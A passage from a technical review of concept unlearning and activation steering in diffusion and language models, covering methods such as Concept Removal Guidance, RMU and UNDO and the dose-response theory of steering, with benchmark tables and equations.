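The result is large when the user's prompt strongly affects the prediction and brings it close to the prediction for the unwanted concept. The method combines the results from the steps so far with a forecast based on the model's current estimate of the finished image. It does nothing if the total is below a limit, τ, but if the total is above τ, it makes the smallest change that would bring it back down to τ. Choi and colleagues found that multiplying this change by a constant greater than 1 made the suppression more reliable.

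The threshold τ used by Choi and colleagues is a limit that the developer sets, not a dose at which the behavior suddenly changes. Suppose τ is 1 and three images have estimates of 0.5, 1.2 and 3. The first gets no correction, and the other two get corrections in proportion to their surpluses of 0.2 and 2. An image just over the limit gets only a tiny correction, so the rule itself contains no jump. When Choi and colleagues varied τ and the constant, they found a trade-off between reducing successful attacks and keeping images matched to harmless prompts. At the same rate of successful attacks, images made with their method matched harmless prompts better than those made with negative prompting.

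Sparse autoencoders can also be used to adjust the strength of suppression. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues present SAEParate, which finds the features most specific to a concept and multiplies their activations by a chosen number during generation. A multiplier of 1 would leave a feature unchanged, 0 would remove it, and a negative number reverses its sign. For every style, they suppressed a single feature with a multiplier of −0.1, which is like partial ablation with λ = 1.1. For objects, they tuned both the multiplier and the number of features.

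The tests of SAEParate covered 50 of the UnlearnCanvas styles, all 20 objects, and particular combinations of the two, such as dogs in a cartoon style. In the table, "removed" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer detects the target. The last two columns show how well each method preserves the style and the object when the target is a combination. SAeUron is an earlier method based on a sparse autoencoder, while ESD and SalUn change the model's weights.

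| Method | Style removed | Object removed | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 99.6% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 78.8% | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 92.2% | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 86.9% | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

SAEParate does better than SAeUron mainly because Kim and colleagues train the autoencoder to use different features for different concepts. In an ordinary autoencoder, cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers may share features, so suppressing one damages the other. But the table shows only one dose for each concept, and every SAEParate multiplier is negative, so we can't tell from it whether the model would draw half a style, all of it or none at a multiplier of 0.5.

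### Are the gradual results really gradual?

The share of images that contain a concept can fall gradually even if the concept disappears from each image all at once. Suppose the doses at which nudity disappears from different images are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The share of images with nudity would then fall in a straight line from 100% at a dose of 2 to 0% at a dose of 8. Adversarial prompts probably vary much more than the uniform prompts of UnlearnCanvas in how strongly they evoke a concept, so we expect the share to fall more gradually for them even if the change in each image is just as sudden.

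SAeUron's 78.8% for objects is ambiguous in the same way. The method could remove about four objects in five completely, or it could remove each object from about four images in five. Choi and colleagues' test of painting styles has this problem too. They asked 30 people which of five artists' styles each image showed. People recognized Van Gogh's style in 84% of the original model's images, 38% after negative prompting and 26% after Concept Removal Guidance. Guessing at random would give 20%, so 26% is close to complete removal. The 38% could come from a minority of images that kept the full style or from faint traces in most of them. A developer who wants to weaken the style would need the second result.

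The doses are not comparable either. In weight interpolation, every image at a given mixture comes from the same changed model, whereas in Concept Removal Guidance, one value of τ produces corrections that vary across images and steps. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same concept with the same prompts and plot the result for each image separately.

The choice of prompts also affects whether a concept counts as gone. The UnlearnCanvas prompts name the concept directly. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pass such a test for horses and still draw one when someone asks for "a jockey at the racetrack". STEREO, one of the most aggressive of the 13 methods they compared, produced the target concept in only 3.5% of indirect tests, but it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts such as donkeys.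 SEOT scored 85 but produced the target in 24.5% of indirect tests. A mixture just past its threshold for direct prompts might therefore still produce the concept from indirect ones.

Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum for the damage that erasing a concept must do to others:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ is the average shift in the model's activations for other concepts. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy, estimated at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target. L is the maximum rate at which the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations shift.

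If L is fixed, allowing the target to appear half the time (ε = 0.5) halves the guaranteed minimum damage, so partial suppression looks like a reasonable tradeoff. But if a small shift in activations can switch a concept off, L must be large, and that minimum is small even for complete removal. The interpolation experiment doesn't show whether L is large, because it measures the dose in weights, and the activations might themselves jump at the threshold.

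## Does unlearning in language models work by degrees?

Unlearning in language models works by degrees only to a limited extent, at least when someone gradually mixes a model's original weights with its unlearned ones. Cheng and Amiri found that the mixed model behaves much like the original for much of the way, and that strong forgetting begins only once the weights pass a certain point. Image models also lose concepts abruptly, but in language models some signs of forgetting appear before others.

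### Mixing in the unlearned weights

Cheng and Amiri used five unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the data it should forget. GradDiff does the same while also training the model to keep doing well on other data. NPO and SimNPO treat the unwanted text as a bad answer that the model should make less likely. RMU, which has its own section below, redirects the model's activations. The researchers sampled 16 evenly spaced mixtures along each path and drew on three benchmarks:

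| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measures of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Overlap with the original answers; similarity to a model retrained without the data |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Verbatim recall; knowledge of the content; privacy leakage |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

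On MUSE, verbatim recall fell before knowledge of the content did. On TOFU, overlap with the original answers fell first, and similarity to a retrained model rose later and less smoothly. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". A developer who stops partway might therefore get a model that no longer quotes a news article but can still answer questions about it. That could be enough for a publisher worried about copying, but not for someone trying to remove hazardous knowledge.

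Verbatim recall may fall before short-answer accuracy partly because of how the two are measured. Reciting a long passage requires many correct tokens in a row, so a small loss of accuracy on each token hurts recitation more than short answers. If a model picks the right next token 99% of the time, it gets through 100 tokens without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 95%, it does so only about 0.6% of the time, although it would still get most one-word answers right. The MUSE score gives credit for partial overlap, which weakens the effect, but verbatim recall could still fall first even if forgetting doesn't happen in two separate stages.

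The late improvement on TOFU has a similar problem. Its "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and Cheng and Amiri count anything above 0.05 as good unlearning. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 400 answers from each model, the p-value stays below one in a million as the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, then reaches about 0.04 at a gap of 0.1 and about 0.70 at 0.05. A model could therefore approach the retrained one steadily while its forget quality stays near zero and then rises sharply. This can't explain the order on MUSE, where both memorization scores measure overlap between texts.

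Cheng and Amiri also report many smooth curves, but these connect two unlearned models, so they don't show that forgetting builds up gradually. For example, the curves between two NPO models trained with different random seeds are smooth on MUSE, but both models have already forgotten the data, so the curves show only that the models in between have forgotten it too. A smooth curve can even mean that neither model forgot much. The curves became smoother with larger models and larger sets of data to forget, but the unlearning got worse.

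Along a smooth path between two RMU models on the MUSE news articles, the memorization scores barely changed while the privacy leakage score varied between −100 and +100. Two models with similar memorization scores may therefore differ a lot in how much they reveal about their training data.

### Does a loss barrier get in the way?

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, found no useful intermediate model on a straight line in parameter space between an original image classifier and an unlearned one. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tried to make the classifier forget a random tenth of its training images. Unlearning succeeds here if the classifier does no better on those images than a model that never saw them. By this standard, the best model on the line was always the fully unlearned one.

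Shi and Wang blame loss barriers. There is a barrier between two models if the loss somewhere on the line rises above the weighted average of the losses at the ends:

L(θ(t)) > (1 − t)L(θ₀) + tL(θᵤ)

For example, if the loss is 0.1 at one end and 0.3 at the other, we would expect at most 0.2 at the midpoint. A loss of 1.5 there would mean that the line crosses a barrier. This can happen because a network's weights depend on each other, so averaging two sets that each work well can produce a set that doesn't.

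But the CIFAR-10 result could occur without a barrier. A model retrained without the chosen images misclassified 10.5% of them. The three unlearned models at the ends of the lines misclassified only 0.06% (gradient ascent), 0.4% (further training on the retained images) and 4.1% (training on random labels), so all three had forgotten too little. A mixture with the original model would normally forget even less, so we would expect t = 1 to be the best point even on a smooth line.

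Cheng and Amiri's mixtures stayed close to the original model and then began to forget. A barrier on the data the model should keep would instead have made models in the middle of the line worse at ordinary tasks than those at either end. The results look more like a plateau with an edge, similar to the plateaus researchers have found in activations.

Shi and Wang got better results from a curved path:

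θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θᵤ

The extra set of weights, θ_c, bends the path and is trained so that models along it do well on the retained images and badly on the ones to forget. The best model was always between t = 0.75 and t = 1, and often a range of models beat the one at t = 1. In one case, the unlearned model at t = 1 misclassified 7.0% of the forgotten images, while the best model on the path misclassified 10.3%, close to the target of 10.5%.

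This gives developers a choice of models without repeated training, but t no longer means what it did on the straight line. The model at t = 0.75 can have forgotten more than the model at t = 1, because training has pushed the middle of the path toward forgetting.

Another way to set the dose is to train the original model further on the unwanted data, measure how the weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change. Shi and Wang tuned this multiple extensively to remove a whole category of images, but the model kept forgetting either too little or too much. On CIFAR-10, at a multiple of 0.2, the model misclassified only 25% of the images in the unwanted category, yet its accuracy on the training images from other categories was already 93%, compared with almost 100% for a retrained model. This differs from a threshold effect because much of the damage occurs before most of the forgetting,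 so there may be no usable range of multiples. But on a larger dataset, ImageNet-100, a multiple of 0.9 removed 98% of the category and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### RMU and its coefficient

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) has an explicit strength setting, but it applies during training. The method, which dates from 2024, trains a model to minimize

‖h(forget) − cu‖² + r‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

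Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation, and u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout. The first term pulls the activations for unwanted text toward the same meaningless point, cu, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations for other text near their original values, and r sets its weight. The coefficient c sets the target's distance from the origin. Unlike a steering coefficient, it can't be changed after training, so every point on a dose–response curve requires a new training run.

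*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) studied this coefficient in Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Larger values of c aligned the activations more closely with u, as intended. They also reduced accuracy more on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but significantly lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

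With the coefficient c set to 6.5, RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations for unwanted text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed. Dang and colleagues conclude that c should exceed the normal length of the activations. This is an empirical finding, since the formula allows training to shorten activations as well as lengthen them. It suggests that c has a minimum effective value, which varies between layers.

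Their solution, Adaptive RMU, sets c to a multiple of the original activation's length for each piece of text. They chose 5 after trying 2, 3, 5 and 10. The table shows the accuracy of both versions at layer 7. Random guessing would give 25% on these tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

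Both versions bring the hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance, and the adaptive one reduces general knowledge slightly more. These results are useful for someone who wants complete suppression, but they reveal little about what happens at half the dose.

Later work has mostly changed where RMU pushes, while developers still choose the strength in much the same way. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a related method reduced WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5% when the random vector stayed fixed, but failed to unlearn when the vector changed at every training step. Pushes in different directions cancel out, so a large coefficient amounts to a large dose only if the direction stays the same.

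*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a stronger push on the parts of the activation that matter most for the unwanted text. It presents the direction of this push as more controlled than RMU's, but the sign of each entry is still random, so any selectivity probably comes from giving those parts more weight. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary RMU mostly changes activations along their main directions of variation, where changes are easy to reverse, and proposes changing them only along the minor directions.

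Researchers still set the unlearning strength by trial and error. Adaptive RMU has become a baseline for newer methods, as in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), but its multiple still needs tuning. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the original RMU and separately tunes the coefficient, the target layer and the set of layers to update.

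### Why training can have a threshold of its own

For methods that train a model to do worse on unwanted data, another dose is the weight given to that goal relative to keeping everything else. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, show mathematically that this weight can have a sharp threshold. They study whether repeated training steps shrink or enlarge small displacements from the model's original parameters. If the displacements shrink, the model returns to where it started and unlearning fails.

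A version with a single weight and no random sampling shows the idea. Each training step changes the displacement w as follows:

w ← w − η[(1 − a)H_r − aH_f]w

Here η is the learning rate, and a is the weight on forgetting, between 0 and 1. H_r and H_f measure how steeply the loss on the retained data and the forgotten data curves upward around the original weights. The retained data pull the model back toward those weights and the forgotten data push it away, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

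Suppose H_r = 3, H_f = 1 and η = 0.1. The two forces balance at a = 0.75. At a = 0.7, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.98, and after 500 steps almost none of it is left. At a = 0.8, each step multiplies it by 1.02, and after 500 steps it is about 20,000 times its original size, though the approximation would have stopped being valid long before then. After only 50 steps, the displacement is 0.36 times its original size in the first case and 2.7 times in the second. The number of steps is therefore also a dose, and stopping early makes the threshold much more gradual.

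In the full analysis, the threshold also depends on how similar the two sets of data are. If they affect the loss in similar directions, the push and the pull tend to cancel out, and unlearning is harder. Chang and Khanna also found, in a small image network, that examples are easier to forget when the model has memorized their random details than when it has learned strong patterns they share with other examples. But a model that escapes its original weights hasn't necessarily forgotten the right thing, and one that moves very far from them may be broken.

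### Hidden or removed?

A model that has passed the visible threshold may have lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. One way to investigate is to ask for the same knowledge in different ways. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from two models. They then asked open-ended questions, which test whether a model can produce an answer, and multiple-choice questions, which test whether it can recognize one.

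After RMU, Gemma 2 2B answered only 7.3% of the open-ended questions correctly but 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones. If it recognized some answers and guessed the rest from four options, it would have to recognize about 25% of them to score 43.4%. It could apparently still recognize many answers that it no longer produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU reduced the open-ended score to 4.2% and the multiple-choice score to 22.8%, which is no better than guessing. Neither format showed much remaining knowledge in Llama, although other tests might.

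Suslik and colleagues suspect that some of the knowledge survives in token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Most erasure methods don't change these embeddings. Their method, EMBER, finds the part of each embedding that relates to the concept and subtracts a multiple of it. A multiple of 1 removes exactly that part, but larger multiples often worked better. Adding EMBER to RMU reduced Gemma's multiple-choice score from 43.4% to 29.9%. However, the open-ended score rose from 7.3% to 12.0%, so improving one measure of forgetting can slightly worsen another.

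Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the question in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature, B. The network calculates each output by adding a fixed number, called a bias, to an internal signal and replacing any negative result with zero. If the bias is negative enough, the output is zero whether the signal is strong or weak, so the feature looks absent even though the signal still varies with it.

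The researchers measured how well the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 before suppression and 0.504 after it. Restoring the old bias, a single number, raised the score to 0.820. This worked because they had frozen the part of the network that forms the internal signal. When they let that part train at the same rate as the rest, the signal almost vanished and restoring the bias gave only 0.501, though more flexible tests still found traces of B.

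A silent output is therefore compatible with both hiding and near-removal. A nearly silent output can be even more misleading. When a smooth function replaced the network's hard cutoff at zero, suppression reduced the typical size of the output by about 95%, but the output distinguished the inputs as well as before, with a score of 0.851.

Knowledge that a language model has stopped showing can return, even if the model's outputs look right. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models that they trained themselves. They took a model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to imitate one that had learned only English. The two models' outputs became almost identical, but the imitator recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model could learn it. A new model with random weights, trained on the same outputs, did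 not have this advantage, so the hidden ability must have come from the imitator's old weights.

How far the weights move is a poor predictor of whether the forgetting will last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned models and found only a weak rank correlation (−0.36) between this distance and the amount of forgotten material that came back. A score for whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data correlated much more strongly (−0.78). Distance is also an unreliable measure of visible forgetting. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a pruning method moved the weights almost 18 times as far as RMU did, but it lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy only from 58.3% to 51.5%, while RMU lowered it to 47.9%. In weight interpolation, t measures the distance moved as a share of the total, so the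 same t can mean quite different amounts of forgetting for different methods.

Lee, Foote and colleagues also turned the depth of removal into a dose. Their method, UNDO, starts with a model that has already stopped showing an ability. It damages a copy of this model and then trains the copy to imitate the undamaged one:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(suppressed) + αβN

N is random noise and α sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the copy is intact, and at α = 1, with β = 1, it is a random network. In the main experiments β was only 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking the old weights rather than adding noise.

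The researchers varied α, the amount of damage, from 0.1 to 0.8 and measured how firmly the removal held. A score of 0 means no better than ordinary unlearning, and 1 means as good as a model trained without the unwanted data. For Korean, more damage made the removal firmer and required more compute for repairs, in a roughly linear relationship, and α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. Multiplication and division improved meaningfully only when α was 0.55 or higher. Arithmetic seems to have a threshold and Korean a gradual response, but the researchers scored Korean by prediction error, which can change by any small amount, and arithmetic by the share of correct answers.

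Since every copy learns to imitate the same suppressed model, copies with different values of α should behave much alike in ordinary use. The dose α controls how much of the hidden ability remains, which a curve of visible behavior wouldn't show. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but it needed 60–80% as much computing power as that training. In a WMDP test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with much shorter repair training, α = 0.25 made the removal of hazardous knowledge harder to reverse but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5%.

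## Why does a steady push produce an S-shaped response?

Steering produces an S-shaped response because each unit of dose shifts a model's log-odds by a roughly constant amount, which moves the probability slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues base their theory on the calculation in a model's last step. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) instead treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept. Both theories predict smooth curves, though these can be steep.

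### From activations to probabilities

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix that has one row, w_z, for each token z. This gives each token a logit, w_z·h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(z) = e^(w_z·h) / Σ e^(w_y·h)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. If someone adds αv to the activation, the logit of token z becomes

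w_z·(h + αv) = w_z·h + αM(z), where M(z) = w_z·v

M(z) is a fixed number for each token, so every logit moves along a straight line as the dose α grows. If only two answers matter, such as "Yes" and "No", their log-odds are the difference between their logits:

log-odds = (w_yes − w_no)·h + α[M(yes) − M(no)]

The prompt determines where this line starts, and the steering vector determines its slope. Converting the log-odds to a probability gives the logistic curve.

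With more than two tokens, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has three ways to continue "Today I feel", and M is 0 for "okay", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| Dose α | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
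| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

The probability of "happy" rises until the dose reaches about 2.25, then falls as "ecstatic" gains faster. The combined probability of the two words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

Changing all the logits at once can also have side effects. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, steered Gemma 3 4B toward third-person verbs in a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Ideally, probability would have moved from "maintain" to "maintains", but at intermediate doses much of it went to unrelated tokens such as "to". In a model that matches text with images, they steered "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, and partway there the best match was a picture of a cat and a dog together. Their alternative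 adds the steering vector to the probability-weighted average of the token vectors instead of to the activation. This moved probability more directly from the original words and images to the intended ones.

### Single words and whole concepts

In a real model, many layers usually separate the steered activation from the output, so we can't calculate M(z) directly from the steering vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a model so simple that M follows from the training data. They assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another. The model stores a separate activation for each context, turns it into logits with a single matrix, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that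 real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

The steering vector in this model is a difference of means. Since the model's logits are the logarithms of the training probabilities, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels out, M(z) is

M(z) = average log p(z) after contexts with the concept − average log p(z) after contexts without it

If a token follows contexts with the concept 10% of the time and other contexts 1% of the time, M is log 10. Each unit of dose then multiplies that token's weight by ten before rescaling.

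Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the dose increases, almost every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does for "happy". The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it. The peak dose also depends on the context, so the best dose for one prompt may be too high or too low for another.

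Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens in a concept gives its total probability, F:

F(α) = ½[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)]

The function tanh is a rescaled logistic curve, so this is equivalent to saying that the concept's log-odds are r + ν(α), where r is the log-odds before steering and ν(α) is the change due to steering. The slope of ν is the average M of tokens inside the concept minus the average M of tokens outside it, with each token weighted by its current probability. In the table, this slope starts at 1.1 and approaches 2 as "ecstatic" replaces "happy". Because the slope changes, the log-odds aren't exactly linear in α, and the probability curve is S-shaped but not exactly logistic.

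The target concept always becomes more likely as α increases. Suppression is the same curve read in the other direction, with the probability falling toward zero as α becomes more negative. A concept whose tokens all have lower M than the rest becomes steadily less likely as α increases. The paper is less clear about concepts between these extremes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of these concepts returns to its unsteered value at large doses, but their formula implies that it goes to zero, because the tokens with the most extreme M end up with all the probability.

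### What steering costs, and where it stops

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure this by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. For small doses, they show that the increase is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

V is the average variance of M among the tokens that the model would normally produce. The damage has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the damage, whereas the concept's probability initially changes in proportion to the dose.

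This makes small doses seem attractive, but they may do little to suppress a very common behavior. In the first section's example, with log-odds of 4 − 2s, the first 0.1 units of dose lower the probability only from 98.2% to 97.8%. The result also measures how well the model fits its training data, not how useful it is. Changing a model that has learned its data perfectly can only make it worse at predicting that data, even if the change is exactly what the developer wants.

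In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived bounds with shapes similar to those found by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who describe their own later work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. Wolf and colleagues assumed that steering separates desired from undesired answers in the final activation and adds random noise to the logits for unrelated questions. Under these assumptions, the desired behavior has a lower bound that follows a tanh curve. The upper bound on the probability of answering unrelated questions correctly falls by an amount proportional to the square of the dose when the dose is small.

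Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the models' typical behavior, for example from agreeing with racist statements to disagreeing with them, without a very large loss of accuracy on general knowledge. The measured curves looked like tanh but were steeper than expected. The steepness parameter was 0.5 to 3 when they fitted it to the behavior, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it from the final activations. The theory therefore predicted the curves' shape better than their steepness, though this doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a lower bound.

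In a transformer, the logits can't keep changing linearly as the dose grows. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size (normalization) before reading it, and the model normalizes the stream again before computing the logits. The later layers can therefore add only a limited amount to the stream, however large αv becomes. At very large doses, αv outweighs everything else in the stream, and normalization leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then depends on the steering vector and not on the prompt. The cross-entropy levels off for the same reason.

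Normalization makes the response level off at high doses. Suppose an activation has length 10, v has length 1, and the two are at right angles. If we add αv, where α is the dose, and rescale the result to length 1, its component along v is α/√(100 + α²). Doubling the dose from 1 to 2 nearly doubles this component, from 0.10 to 0.20, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises the component only from 0.89 to 0.97.

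Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, observed this bending in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they compared how likely the model was to give an answer that expressed a concept and a matching answer that didn't. The log-odds changed in a nearly straight line at small doses, then bent, and finally leveled off. They describe the curve with

log-odds = (ks + c)D(s) + b

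where s is the dose and k, c and b are constants. D(s) shrinks as steering pushes activations outside the range that the rest of the model can handle. This formula usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the log-odds, and never less than 83% for any combination of model, method and dataset. However, it has nine adjustable numbers once D(s) is written out, so a close fit to a smooth curve is only weak evidence for this explanation. Normalization alone could also flatten the curve.

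Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled a change to the model's weights at a single layer. The linear account predicts this, because the input to the changed layer stays the same and its output moves in proportion to the dose. Weight interpolation mixes the weights of two whole models, which also changes every layer's input, so this argument doesn't apply to the abrupt losses seen there.

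### How well do real models fit?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, depression, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. They built each difference-of-means vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 contrasting texts, which either expressed its opposite or were written by the model from an empty prompt.

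The individual tokens mostly behaved as predicted. When the researchers steered toward joy, tokens such as "joyful" and "laughter" were among the most likely at a dose of 200. As the dose increased, the probability of most leading tokens peaked, while that of a few kept rising. But the tokens that dominated at large doses generally had the most extreme M only when the researchers steered the final layer. This makes sense because the simplified model assumes that the steered layer feeds almost directly into the logits, and only the final layer does.

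The cross-entropy results were also close to the theory. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around a dose of zero and leveled off at large doses in both directions.

The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is weaker. At each dose, the researchers generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each answer expressed the concept. They report that the predicted shape appeared more often than not. Steering in early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and results were messier for lying than for joy. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the model stopped producing words related to the concept.

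In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the early rise.

The original prompt told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. These curves therefore measure whether such words appear, not whether the model behaves coherently. This may be why many of them level off at high doses, while the trait scores that Bas and Novak measured fell.

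The S shape isn't necessarily logistic either. Pinto fitted five kinds of S-shaped curve to data from steered models, and the logistic was the best choice in only one of five cases. The estimated difference in midpoint between chat and agent use varied by up to a factor of three depending on the curve. These results are compatible with the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the slope of the log-odds can change, but they make a midpoint from a logistic fit less certain than it looks.

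### Examples in the prompt push the log-odds too

A model's behavior also depends on the examples in its prompt. Bigelow and colleagues describe both influences with Bayes' rule, according to which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a certain concept, such as a persona, applies to the conversation. Steering changes the model's prior belief in the concept, and examples add evidence for it:

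log-odds = b + as + γN^β

Here s is the dose, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds without steering or examples. The constants a and γ set how strongly the model responds to each influence. The exponent β is less than 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues included it because earlier studies had found these diminishing returns.

The steering term assumes that concepts are directions. If a logistic classifier can read a concept from an activation, adding the concept's direction raises the classifier's log-odds by the same amount per unit of dose, whatever the prompt. This can be interpreted as a change in prior belief, but because the terms are added, interpreting steering as a fixed amount of evidence would fit the data equally well.

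The main experiment used five personas that Llama 3.1 8B rarely adopts by default, including narcissism and a belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model couldn't score well by always agreeing. The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the prompt, with every answer matching the persona, and steered the model at 29 doses, which gave 725 combinations of prompt length and dose for each persona. For each combination, they averaged the probability of a matching answer over 100 prompts. They then fitted the four constants to these averages.

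To test the equation, they repeatedly left out a few neighboring doses, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Many of these averages lie on long plateaus near 1, which any reasonable S-shaped curve would get roughly right, so the result is a little less impressive than it sounds. Predicting the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not is a harder test, and the correlation for that was 0.97.

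The equation worked about as well for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen's correlation for the crossover point was lower, at 0.91. It also worked when the examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). The fit was weaker for traits the model already showed readily, such as an interest in music (0.87). Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

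The equation holds only for moderate doses, between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. At larger doses, the probability of a matching answer moved toward 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. We would expect this if the output no longer depended on the prompt, since half of the matching answers are "Yes" and half are "No".

Where the equation holds, the effect of a dose depends heavily on how close the model is to the crossover point. Suppose the log-odds that the model adopts the persona are −6 + 2s + 1.5√N. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

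| Examples | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 73% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Moving one column to the right always adds 2 to the log-odds, but the effect on the probability varies. With no examples, raising the dose from 0 to 1 increases the probability by less than two percentage points. With four examples, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the probability by 46 points. Adding examples also has an uneven effect. At a dose of 1, going from 4 examples to 16 raises the probability from 27% to 88%, but going from 16 to 36 adds only 11 points.

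The midpoint dose also moves, from 3 with no examples to 1.5 with four and 0 with sixteen. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at the crossover point:

N* = [−(b + as)/γ]^(1/β)

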